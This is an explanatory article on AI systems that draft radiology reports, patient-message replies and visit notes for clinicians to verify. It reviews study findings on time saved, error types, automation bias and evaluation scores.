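# AI drafts checked by clinicians: radiology reports, surgical feedback and patient messages

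## What does it mean for AI to draft and a clinician to verify?

In several areas of medicine, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft texts that clinicians used to write themselves. A radiologist may open an X-ray and find a report already written, and a family doctor may open a patient's message and find a suggested reply. The draft counts as a medical document only after the clinician has compared it with the evidence, corrected it and signed it. Staff shortages explain much of the appeal. Low-income countries have 1.9 radiologists per million residents, compared with 97.9 in high-income countries, according to the introduction to Bai, Zhang and colleagues' *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026). In most regions, demand for imaging has outgrown the supply of people who can read it.

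An AI draft is a text or assessment as the system produced it. In verification, a clinician checks the draft against its source (the image, chart or video) and then approves, edits or rejects it. The final text is the version that a clinician has approved and that enters the record or reaches the patient or trainee. The drafting software is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and writes by predicting what comes next. For scans, it is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

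### One chest X-ray, from scanner to signature

Suppose a 30-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden pain on the left side of his chest. The doctor suspects a pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly collapses, and orders a chest X-ray. The hospital works like the 12-hospital American system where *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied AI drafts in live use.

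Once the technologist has taken the X-ray, a server collects it along with an earlier one for comparison, if there is one, and clinical data such as the type of examination, the reason for it, and the name of the radiologist who will read it. The model then drafts the report, which took a median of three seconds in Huang and colleagues' deployment. Like any radiology report, the draft has two parts. The findings describe what the image shows, structure by structure, and the impression (some hospitals call it the conclusion) answers the referring doctor's question. For this patient, the findings end with "No pneumothorax", and the impression is that the chest looks normal.

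The radiologist sees the draft as pre-filled fields in the reporting software normally used for dictation. To verify it, the radiologist can check each sentence against the image and must also search the image for anything the draft leaves out. On this image, a thin line near the top of the left lung with no lung markings beyond it shows a small pneumothorax, so the draft is wrong.

If the radiologist approved the draft, the mistake would go into the record. Rejecting it would mean deleting the draft and dictating a new report. The radiologist instead edits the draft, replacing the false sentence with "small left apical pneumothorax", and must also change the impression so that the report doesn't contradict itself. The radiologist then signs the report, and the emergency doctor uses the final text to decide on treatment, probably without ever knowing what the draft contained.

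The patient is invented, but the error is realistic. Huang and colleagues found 33 radiographs with an unexpected pneumothorax serious enough for the radiologist to alert the clinical team. A screening system that used the model's reports missed nine. In eight of the nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the model's report had ruled out a significant one.

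*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026), a systematic review of 101 studies, classes a missed finding of this kind as an omission error. A commission error is a finding in the report that nothing in the source supports. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Amy Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of a draft that refers to an earlier scan that never took place. Unlike a commission error, an omission often leaves the reader no sentence to check.

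### The resident and the attending

Radiology departments divided their work this way long before AI could draft reports. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) writes a preliminary report, and an attending (the senior radiologist in charge) corrects and signs it. Under a University of Toledo policy, residents on call record a preliminary interpretation and an attending reviews it the next day. Intelerad's *Resident Over-Reads Workflows*, a manual for reporting software, lists the senior radiologist's duties as reviewing the report, giving feedback and signing it.

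Senior radiologists rarely find serious mistakes in residents' reports, but they routinely make smaller changes. In *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment*, residents and faculty had major disagreements on 1.7% of all reports and 1.4% of plain X-rays. The overall rate fell from 1.8% for residents in their third year after medical school to 1.5% for those in their fifth. In *The Role of Report Comparison, Analysis, and Discrepancy Categorization in Resident Education*, attendings signed only 31% of 277 resident reports unchanged.

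Attendings also differ in how much they edit. Richard Sharpe Jr. and colleagues at Thomas Jefferson University Hospitals compared the preliminary and final reports of 15,659 neuroradiology examinations from 2011. According to AuntMinnie's *Can the editing process of residents' preliminary reports be improved?*, they found that the attendings who read the most cases made the fewest edits. Those attendings may have had less time, or they may have cared less about wording. An edit count cannot show which, and the same is true when a hospital reports how little its clinicians change their AI drafts.

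A clinician who checks an AI draft has no junior colleague to share the responsibility. When a resident writes the draft, the attending can ask what they saw, and the resident has a professional reputation to protect and will remember the correction. Software offers none of this, and a model does not improve after a correction unless engineers use the corrections in its training. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), no liability passes to an AI system as long as a clinician makes the final decision. Many radiologists seem to accept that. Of 18 interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, nine would take full responsibility for AI-related errors themselves, four would place it with the developers and four were unsure. *Beyond the algorithm*, an ethics review, warns against calling the software an "assistant" because the word suggests a moral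 standing that a tool does not have.

An AI draft can also read smoothly even when it is wrong, whereas an unsure resident tends to leave traces, such as a hedge or a clumsy sentence, that an experienced attending reads as a signal to look harder. When Bai and colleagues asked evaluators to judge language alone, the evaluators had difficulty telling the model's chest X-ray reports from the radiologists' published ones. When experts compared whole reports, three or more of them preferred the model's version in just 15.3% of cases. *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, a blinded comparison of spine MRI reports, similarly found that the radiologists' reports were clearly better, but that readers, especially non-specialists, sometimes mistook the AI's reports for human work.

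A model can also draft far more reports than a resident. The residents in the study of on-call reporting had each collected scores on about 2,750 reports by the time they graduated. The model in Huang and colleagues' study produced reports for 97,651 radiographs in 80 days, about 1,200 a day, so it passed the residents' total in less than three days. A model's blind spot also affects cases at all hours in every hospital that runs it, rather than only the cases on one resident's shifts.

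In Bai and colleagues' trial at three Chinese hospitals, two radiologists checked each AI draft. A junior radiologist worked from the draft to produce a report, and a senior radiologist then revised and finalized it.

### Inboxes, operating rooms and visit notes

Patients in many health systems can write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app tied to the medical record. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, received 2.2 million requests for medical advice from 188,828 primary care patients between 2018 and 2023, and 4,152 clinicians sent 1.6 million replies, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*. Epic, a large American maker of medical record software, sells a tool that drafts replies to patient messages for clinicians to review, edit and send. Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami adopted it in 2023 after a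 surge in messages during the pandemic, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Not 'built in a vacuum'*. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, uses a related Epic tool to draft notes that explain test results to patients in plain language.

The steps for a patient message match those for the X-ray, except that the source is the patient's chart and the clinician presses send instead of signing. But the reader is a layperson, who may be unable to notice a wrong dose. Clinicians can also ignore the draft and write their own reply, and many do. Hospitals therefore track the utilization rate, which is either the share of available drafts that clinicians start from or the share of sent replies that started from an AI draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was low in the live pilots it covers, and that clinicians nearly always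 edited the drafts they used.

Surgical training fits the draft-and-verify pattern less closely. A surgeon in training needs formative feedback, meaning comments during or after a task that help with the next attempt, and has traditionally got it from a senior surgeon who stands at the table or watches the video afterwards. An AI system that analyses the video or the movement of the instruments often supplies measurements, such as how long a step took or how far the instruments travelled, or a category for the performance, rather than finished text. The instructor turns these into advice, often spoken, and there may be no document to sign. Some training simulators show the result straight to the trainee without anyone verifying it.

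AI scribes, which draft the note of a visit, follow the stricter form. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, an LLM condenses the transcript into a note, and the clinician reviews the note before it goes into the record. *For the record*, a review of the technology by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when notes made by speech recognition were reviewed. It adds that omissions are especially hard to find, because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. A radiologist can always look at the image again, but a doctor checking a scribe's note may have only memory to go on, since some products delete the recording.

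### Who goes first

Drafting differs from other uses of AI in the same departments because the AI writes first and a clinician then checks its work. An autonomous system issues its result without that check. Radiologists debated autonomous AI for chest X-rays at the RSNA's 2025 meeting, and in an informal poll 68.4% of respondents sided with the speaker who thought current models were not accurate or reliable enough to work alone. Hong says in RSNA's article that AI can help to draft and interpret reports but is "just not ready to sign them".

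AI can also review images after clinicians have made their decision. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a breast-screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. If they agreed that a woman did not need to return but the AI flagged her images as suspicious, the case went to an arbitrator. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women screened. The AI could not have swayed the two radiologists, because they had formed their opinions before anyone saw its result.

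A third arrangement reverses the roles. The radiologist writes the report, and software compares it with what an image-analysis program has detected, raising an alert only where the two disagree. A human still makes the final decision.

A clinician who checks an AI draft sees the machine's answer before forming their own. This puts them at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Experimenters have produced this bias in mammography readers of every level of experience. The opposite failing is aversion, where the clinician distrusts the system so much that they rewrite drafts that were fine. Appropriate reliance means accepting a draft where it is right and correcting it where it is wrong.

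The most direct measure of the check is the catch rate, the share of errors in drafts that the reviewing clinician corrects before signing. It enters into a simple sum:

errors in final texts = errors in drafts × (1 − catch rate) + errors the clinician adds

Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 100 errors and reviewers correct 80 of them, so 20 reach the record. A better model then produces 1,000 drafts with only 50 errors. If reviewers come to expect clean drafts and catch only half the errors, 25 reach the record, and the better model has led to worse reports. These figures are made up, and whether reviewers do relax in this way is an empirical question. It is hard to study because a hospital's logs record only the errors that clinicians corrected. To count the errors they missed, someone else has to go back to the source material.

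### Three promises

Advocates of AI drafts say the drafts will save time, make the final text more accurate, and earn the trust of clinicians and patients. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one.

Researchers measure time as how long the clinician spends on the text, or as turnaround time, which runs from the arrival of a scan or message to the signed report or sent reply. Many add the edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. The usual measure of accuracy is the clinically significant discrepancy, a disagreement between a report and an expert reviewer that could change the patient's care. Trust is harder to assess. Surveys can measure it, but more trust is an improvement only if the drafts are reliable enough to justify it, because a clinician who trusts them too much will catch fewer errors.

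AI drafts can deliver one promised benefit without delivering another. In Huang and colleagues' live study, radiologists worked faster with drafts, but the accuracy of their reports stayed the same. The effects on time also vary. Huang, Zhu and Ni describe a study of brain MRI in which AI assistance shortened reading from 61 to 53 seconds, whereas drafts of the impression increased editing time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in drafts they rated close to their own standard, but they reported no significant time savings because they still had to check all of it.

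## How are the drafts made, and how good are they before anyone edits them?

A clinician has to check the whole draft because nothing in it marks the errors. A clinician who knows what information the model received and what its training rewarded has a better idea of where to look for errors.

### From pixels to sentences

MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, has a typical design. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, built it from 2.4 million Mayo examinations. A neural network called an image encoder divides the X-ray into a 37-by-37 grid and produces a list of numbers for each of the 1,369 squares. A smaller network, the adapter, converts these lists into the form an LLM uses to represent words. The LLM then writes the findings from the converted image and ordinary text.

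The model was trained to predict, word by word, what a radiologist had written about the same images. This taught it a good deal of radiology, but also which phrases are common. About 9% of the Mayo reports had findings of four words or fewer. On inspection, these appeared to be normal examinations, so the team replaced the short findings with a standard paragraph that ends "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion." As a result, more than 200,000 reports ended with the same sentence. When the evidence in an image is faint, the model is likely to write a stock phrase like this one.

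The model can also use a side view, the previous X-ray with its report, and the indication, which is the referring doctor's reason for the examination. The indication helps it select the findings relevant to the doctor's question. The earlier image and report let it describe changes, such as a catheter that has moved since yesterday, and make it less likely to mention an earlier scan that never happened. MAIRA-X writes only the findings, not the impression.

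CT is harder because one scan consists of hundreds of slices. *Astra* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts reports on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Software first reduces the scan to 160 slices. An encoder for three-dimensional images turns these into 490 lists of numbers, which another network compresses to 32. The LLM therefore works from 32 lists for a whole chest or abdomen, whereas the one in MAIRA-X has 1,369 for a single flat image. The model receives no patient history or earlier scan.

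Before training began, another LLM rewrote the radiologists' reports, which came from several institutions, into one format with a fixed order of body regions. It deleted negative statements such as "no pleural effusion", since many of them came from hospital templates, and reworded comparisons with earlier scans. Astra first learned to reproduce these rewritten reports. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards the better ones. Astra produced eight drafts for each scan, and the program compared each draft with the radiologist's report, region by region. It looked for the same terms for size, location, appearance and diagnosis, and it accepted synonyms. For each draft it calculated

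advantage = (score of the draft − mean score of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight scores

and made drafts with a positive advantage more likely in future. Going region by region prevents the program from matching a liver cyst in the report with a kidney cyst in the draft, which an earlier scoring method could do.

This second stage raised the score for naming diseases by about 11% on scans from the training sources and 32% on scans from elsewhere. But in one collection of chest scans, 39.6% of the drafts improved substantially and 21.9% got worse.

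Researchers often sum up such results in an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) with recall (the share of true findings that the draft reports). A perfect draft scores 1. On the same collection, Astra scored 0.55 for 18 abnormalities, against 0.42 for a model that Wang and colleagues had trained on that collection. Astra's drafts still leave a lot for the radiologist to do. Its reported findings were more often correct than those of a conventional image classifier, but it missed more abnormalities. If a draft doesn't mention the pancreas, the pancreas may be normal or Astra may have missed a tumour there, because the training reports contained no negative statements.

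### Scoring a draft

Most scores compare the draft with a radiologist's report on the same scan, and the oldest ones count shared words. BLEU measures how many short runs of words in the draft also occur in the radiologist's report, and penalizes very short drafts. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with different endings as matches. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order and calculates an F1 score from its length.

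ROUGE-L can score a dangerously wrong draft higher than a correct one. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left apical pneumothorax", and one draft reads "There is no left apical pneumothorax". The two share five words in the same order. The draft has six words and the radiologist's sentence has seven, so precision is 5/6, recall is 5/7 and the ROUGE-L score is 0.77. Another draft, "Tiny pneumothorax at the left apex", is correct but shares only one word in order, so it scores 0.15.

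*RadMatch* (2026), which proposes a finding-by-finding alternative, argues that word overlap penalizes paraphrase and misses factual errors. Sharma and colleagues add that even random or template sentences can score well. Still, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of dental CT reports, found that drafts with more overlap had fewer omissions (correlations of −0.45 to −0.48) and, less clearly, fewer wrong statements (−0.32 to −0.36). Presumably an omission lowers the overlap because it removes words that the radiologist used, while a wrong statement may differ from the right one by a single "no".

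A second method compares a fixed list of findings instead of the wording. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) explains that a program called CheXbert marks each of 14 observations in both reports as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Researchers then compare the marks. This would catch the false "no pneumothorax". But the list has just one entry for all support devices, so a feeding tube in the lung counts the same as one in the stomach. Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote a separate test for the type, position and movement of each tube. They also used RadFact, in which an LLM splits both reports into single statements and checks whether the other report supports each one. Unsupported statements in the draft may be inventions, while those in the radiologist's report may point to omissions from the draft.

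Researchers judge these automatic scores by how well they agree with radiologists' error counts. For ReXVal, the best-known set of such counts, six radiologists compared generated reports with the originals in 50 cases. They counted errors in six categories and marked each as clinically significant or not. When *CRIMSON* (2026) tested an LLM-based scoring method against ReXVal's counts of significant errors, the version that weighted errors by severity agreed best. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues against single scores because a harmless error and a dangerous one may lower the score by the same amount. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that agreement with ReXVal is weak evidence that a score will be reliable in practice, because the radiologists gave no reasons for their counts.

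Even the ReXVal radiologists compared the drafts with the original reports, so a correct draft loses points if the original is wrong. A fairer test requires someone to check the drafts against the images.

### Nine radiologists and 600 X-rays

Sharma and colleagues ran such a test, in which nine Mayo radiologists reviewed 600 examinations. Half were typical of the wards where the clinic plans to use MAIRA-X, and half were chosen because the patient had at least one catheter or tube. Three reviewers judged each report alongside the images, without knowing whether the model or a colleague had written it. They were to ignore style and to mark an error as critical if it could affect the patient's care. The results cover the 561 examinations with complete ratings.

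| | Original reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports acceptable without changes | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Reports with a wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Reports with an omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |

The first row, where the drafts look almost as good as the originals, is the least informative. Many sentences in a chest X-ray report are routine, and the row can't include omissions, where the gap between the drafts and the originals was largest.

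The three most senior reviewers then rechecked every case in which anyone had marked a critical error. By majority vote, they confirmed critical errors in 1.2% of the originals and 3.1% of the drafts. Both rates were lower than in the first round, but the drafts' rate went from about 1.5 times the originals' rate to more than 2.5 times.

For more than 80% of the sentence errors and omissions, in both the drafts and the originals, only one of the three reviewers noticed the problem. A hospital that gives each draft to one radiologist can therefore expect the corrections to depend on who is on duty. About 15% of the originals also needed a change, and the model had learned from reports like these.

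MAIRA-X had particular trouble with misplaced tubes. Only 7.7% of the tubes in Mayo's reports were in the wrong place, so the model had few examples to learn from, even after the team doubled the share of misplaced tubes in the training data. Misplaced tubes are also among the findings most likely to need immediate action, and Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check every tube position on the image, regardless of the draft.

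### How a reply gets into the inbox

A patient's message is already text, and the software's main task is to choose what to send to the LLM. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of Epic's tool that New York University (NYU) tried in 2023. One model classifies the incoming message as being about laboratory results, a prescription refill, paperwork or general medical advice. The category determines the prompt (the written instructions for the LLM) and the chart extracts sent with it. The extracts include recent test results for a question about laboratory results, and the list of current medications for a refill request. The LLM, which was GPT-4 at NYU, then writes a reply that appears in the clinician's inbox with the patient's message.

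The NYU team asked 16 primary care physicians to rate drafts and real staff replies without knowing which was which. The two were about equal on content, with the drafts scoring 3.53 out of 5 and the staff replies 3.41, but the drafts did better on communication style. When the physicians explained their low content ratings, they more often faulted staff replies for being incomplete and drafts for being irrelevant.

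In *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), a study by Chen, Guevara and colleagues at Mass General Brigham in Boston, six radiation oncologists assessed the safety of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one rating a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. The drafts averaged 169 words, while the doctors' own replies averaged 34.

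Other early results varied widely. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, eye specialists found between 54% and 90% of drafts appropriate, depending on the subspecialty. In another, urologists considered 47% acceptable. Most of the research used simulated or de-identified messages, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, and such messages tend to be tidier than real ones.

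*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) used real patient messages from Ohio State University and lists exactly what the model received, which few studies do. The model always had the patient's preferred name and pharmacy. For general messages it also had the patient's age, allergies and future appointments. For clerical messages it had the medication list, the employer's name and test results from the previous 2,922 hours (about 122 days). It never had a doctor's note, and it drafted replies to general questions about drugs without the medication list. Privacy rules, the price of sending more text and technical limits explain these gaps. Other hospitals give the model more information. For example, the drafting system in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) had the last note and the earlier messages in the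 thread.

Two Ohio State physicians assessed 201 drafts from GPT-3.5, already an old model, after the hospital had revised its prompts several times. Of these drafts, 26.4% had only strengths, 27.4% had only weaknesses, and the rest had both. The drafts were courteous and set out the next steps well, but 44.3% had a weakness in the information they gave. Among the 56 general drafts with poor information, 34 didn't give patients what they wanted to know, 21 were wrong about how the clinic works, and 11 had other factual errors. Some had more than one of these faults.

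### Counting the edits

Ratings show whether clinicians like a draft but give little information about how much they would have to change. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the amount of editing at Dartmouth in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They collected about 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and their clinicians, but used 144,000 of them for training and ran the tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

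Their measure of editing load takes one expert clinician's reply as the target and splits it into sentences. For each sentence, an LLM acting as judge looks for matching content in the draft. A sentence without a match counts as an expected addition. Anything left over in the draft counts as an expected deletion. The score is then an F1:

precision = matches ÷ (matches + deletions)

recall = matches ÷ (matches + additions)

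edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a draft has ten sentences and two of them match the expert's four-sentence reply, the clinician would delete eight sentences and add two. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and the edit-F1 is about 0.29, which the researchers would read as a 29% saving in edits.

Three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers did much worse. On messages for which paid experts had written an ideal reply, the models' average precision was 0.07 and their recall 0.26. A clinician would have to delete nearly everything in the draft and add about three quarters of what the expert wanted to say.

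The drafts' worst fault was that they offered answers when a clinician would have asked the patient a question. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% of the unadapted models' drafts. Those drafts gave a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. The drafts were also too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

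But a low edit-F1 doesn't prove that a draft is bad. When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. The doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) found most of the AI answers correct and still rewrote them to sound less like a textbook. At NYU, physicians who rated the same reply hardly agreed on whether it was usable. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none, was 0.012.

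The Dartmouth team's remedy is a training method called TADPOLE. The researchers first worked with 13 primary care physicians and nurses to identify eight themes in good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and a backup plan in case the patient gets worse. Software agents, each responsible for one theme, helped produce pairs of better and worse replies, and the researchers trained the small models to favour the better one. Follow-up questions improved most. The models' F1 score for matching clinicians on when to ask them rose from 0.17 to 0.79 for questions about symptoms and from 0.08 to 0.49 for questions about medication.

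The headline 33% improvement over unadapted models is a relative gain from a low base: on one test set, the average edit-F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.20. The headline 26% reduction in editing came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, with the eight themes written into its prompt. The best TADPOLE model reduced editing by 25%, which is slightly more than a colleague's reply would and impressive for a model small enough to keep patients' data inside the hospital.

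Both figures are estimates of edits, and nobody timed the clinicians. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once doctors edit less than 30% of the content. A draft that saves a quarter of the edits still leaves three quarters, which is far above 30%, though the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Newer models than those tested may narrow the gap, but they can't close it entirely while two clinicians would answer the same message so differently, unless the model adapts to the individual doctor. Seegmiller and colleagues recommend this but haven't yet tried it.

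### More of the chart

Giving an LLM better information may help more than using a better LLM. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's drafts with those from two systems that the Mayo Clinic runs itself. In both Mayo systems, one model identifies what information the question requires and retrieves it from the medical record and the radiotherapy database. A second model, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the reply. Six clinicians rated the drafts for 51 messages with the patients' charts open, without knowing which system had written each draft.

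| | Epic | Mayo, GPT-4.1 | Mayo, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing effort (1 = none, 4 = major) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The raters thought about 70% of the Mayo drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Mayo's lead was largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the questions got harder, while the Mayo drafts hardly changed. The two Mayo systems used the same planner but different writers and scored almost the same, so retrieval may explain much of their advantage over Epic. However, the study didn't test retrieval separately, and Epic's prompts were also different.

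One reason for caution is that Mayo staff were rating Mayo's own systems, and only one of the six raters was a physician who had finished training. Another is that GPT-4.1 had screened the messages beforehand to keep those that call for clinical reasoning and drop simple administrative requests. Epic's tool may do better in an ordinary inbox, which has plenty of these simple requests, than it did here.

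### Five kinds of error

The mistakes in both kinds of draft fall into five groups. The first three examples below come from clinicians and studies, and the last two are made up.

| Error | Example | Where a reader can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | An X-ray draft makes a comparison with an earlier scan that never took place | In the patient's imaging history |
| Omission | Astra's draft left out a tracheal diverticulum, a small pouch in the wall of the windpipe | On the scan |
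| Wrong detail | A patient asked about donating a kidney, and the draft explained blood donation | In the text, next to the patient's question |
| Outdated chart data | A draft repeats a dose that the patient's specialist changed last week | In the specialist's letter, or by asking the patient |
| Wrong urgency | A draft tells a chemotherapy patient with a fever to rest and call back tomorrow | In the text, if the reader knows the danger |

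Someone who compares the draft with the patient's message can spot only the mistakes about the kidney and the fever, and spotting the one about the fever takes medical training. Comparing the two won't always reveal other mistakes of these kinds. A draft that puts a catheter tip in the wrong vein also contains a wrong detail, but the sentence looks normal until the radiologist finds the tip on the image. The urgency of a message may depend on a blood count that the patient never mentioned.

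Omissions can be easier to notice in message drafts than in radiology reports, because a clinician often knows what a reply should include. The physician who asked about pregnancy needed only the patient's age, sex and symptoms to think of it. A radiologist has no such reason to expect a pouch in the windpipe, and has to search the scan as if there were no draft.

Errors from outdated chart data are the hardest to catch, because the draft matches the part of the record that the model received, and that part is wrong. A clinician who checks a dose against the same medication list will find that it matches. Few studies of draft quality could have detected these errors. The two physicians at Ohio State had no charts and assumed that the model had received accurate information, so their count of flawed drafts leaves out any that relied on old data. The six clinicians at Mayo did have the charts,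 but they agreed less about correctness than about any other quality they rated.

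## What happens when radiologists work from AI drafts?

Radiologists who start from an AI draft usually finish sooner, and so far their reports have been about as accurate as before or somewhat more accurate, though the evidence on accuracy is much more limited than the evidence on speed. The average time saved ranges from 6% to 90%. Draft quality explains only part of that range, and much also depends on which scans the radiologists read and what they would have used instead of a draft.

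### The same X-rays, with and without a draft

Much of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which radiologists report on a fixed set of old images under test conditions. No patient's treatment depends on these reports, so researchers can ask the same radiologist to read each image both with and without a draft.

Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong and colleagues ran such a study in late 2023 and published it in the journal *Radiology* in 2025. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists reported on 758 chest X-rays from a public collection. They wrote the reports themselves in the first session, then in the second edited drafts from AIRead, a model made by the Seoul company Soombit.ai. Reading time fell by 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per X-ray.

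The radiologists also missed fewer abnormalities when they worked from drafts. Their sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that they reported, rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for an abnormal outline of the heart and the structures around it, and from 77.7% to 87.4% for lesions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

Two thoracic radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, scored the reports out of five. The median score was 4.5 for quality and 5 for agreement with the report, both with and without drafts. Scores on both measures still improved significantly in statistical terms when drafts were used. This can happen when most reports are already near the top of the scale and the drafts mainly improve the weaker ones.

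All five readers worked unaided first and with drafts second, so practice may account for some of the gain. A 2026 study by Khoobi and colleagues, also in *Radiology*, has the same weakness, but it includes a comparison that Hong's study lacked. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* summarizes it. Four novices (medical students and residents) and four more experienced residents reported on 35 bedside chest X-rays in three sessions, two weeks apart. They first wrote free text, then filled in a structured form, and finally corrected a form that an AI system had filled in.

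The average report took 88.1 seconds in free text, 37.3 seconds with an empty form and 25 seconds with a form prefilled by AI. The form saved 50.8 seconds, and the AI saved another 12.3. A hospital that switched directly from free text to prefilled forms, and timed its radiologists only before and after, would attribute all 63.1 seconds to the AI, about five times what the AI saved.

Khoobi's team also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they paid more attention to the image when using the structured form than when writing free text, presumably because they had to look at their sentences while writing them. This benefit, too, came from the form rather than from the AI.

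The empty form made no detectable difference to accuracy, whereas the prefilled form improved it for all readers and brought the novices up to the level of the more experienced residents. Practice is less likely to explain this improvement, because the readers had already seen the X-rays twice and had been no more accurate the second time. But the study used only 35 images, and it needs repeating with the sessions in varying order.

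### CT scans and planted errors

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested AI drafts of chest CT reports in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. GPT-4 wrote each draft by inserting the findings from a radiologist's original report into a standard template for a normal scan, so no model had to read the scans. In half of the 20 drafts, they also had GPT-4 introduce one to three errors, such as a false or missing finding.

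One qualified radiologist and two residents alternated between these drafts and the plain normal template, in an order that balanced out the effects of practice. With the drafts, the median time per report fell by 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, or about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29.

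Acosta and colleagues took this as a sign that accuracy had not fallen despite the planted errors. But there were too few errors in total to tell whether the drafts had made the reports appreciably better or worse. The simulated drafts were also unusually good in that, apart from the planted errors, they contained what a radiologist had already found on the same scan. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company one of them had co-founded.

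Wang and colleagues tested real drafts from the CT model Astra in a trial at an outside hospital. Three junior and three mid-level radiologists wrote reports on chest and abdominal scans with and without the drafts. Two senior radiologists then scored the reports for readability, completeness and accuracy, without knowing which ones had started from a draft.

On chest CT, the main benefit was speed. The junior radiologists saved 28% of their time and the mid-level ones 31%. On abdominal CT, they saved only 16% and 6%, respectively, but completeness scores rose by about 11% and accuracy scores by about 9% in both groups.

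Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of organs in the abdomen. Radiologists working alone tend to overlook small kidney cysts, bone lesions and calcified arteries. Astra's drafts mentioned more of these, and the radiologists then had to find each one on the scan and decide whether it was real. This explanation is plausible, although the team didn't measure checking time separately. It also means a department can't expect the full gains in both speed and completeness from the same draft.

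### In a working hospital

Radiologists in a working department can ignore a draft, and they are interrupted by phone calls and colleagues. Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago ran the largest published test under these conditions, with drafts that covered X-rays of every part of the body.

A limited group of radiologists had access to the model and could choose whether to use each draft. The researchers compared 11,980 radiographs that these radiologists had reported with drafts to the same number that they had reported just before first using the model. Both sets had the same proportion of chest X-rays. Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error around this 29-second saving was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be between 8 and 51 seconds.

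Other radiologists in the same sections, who had no access to the drafts, did not get faster over the period, so a general speed-up in the department is an unlikely explanation for the time saving. The saving also remained when the researchers left out each radiologist in turn, so it didn't depend on any one person.

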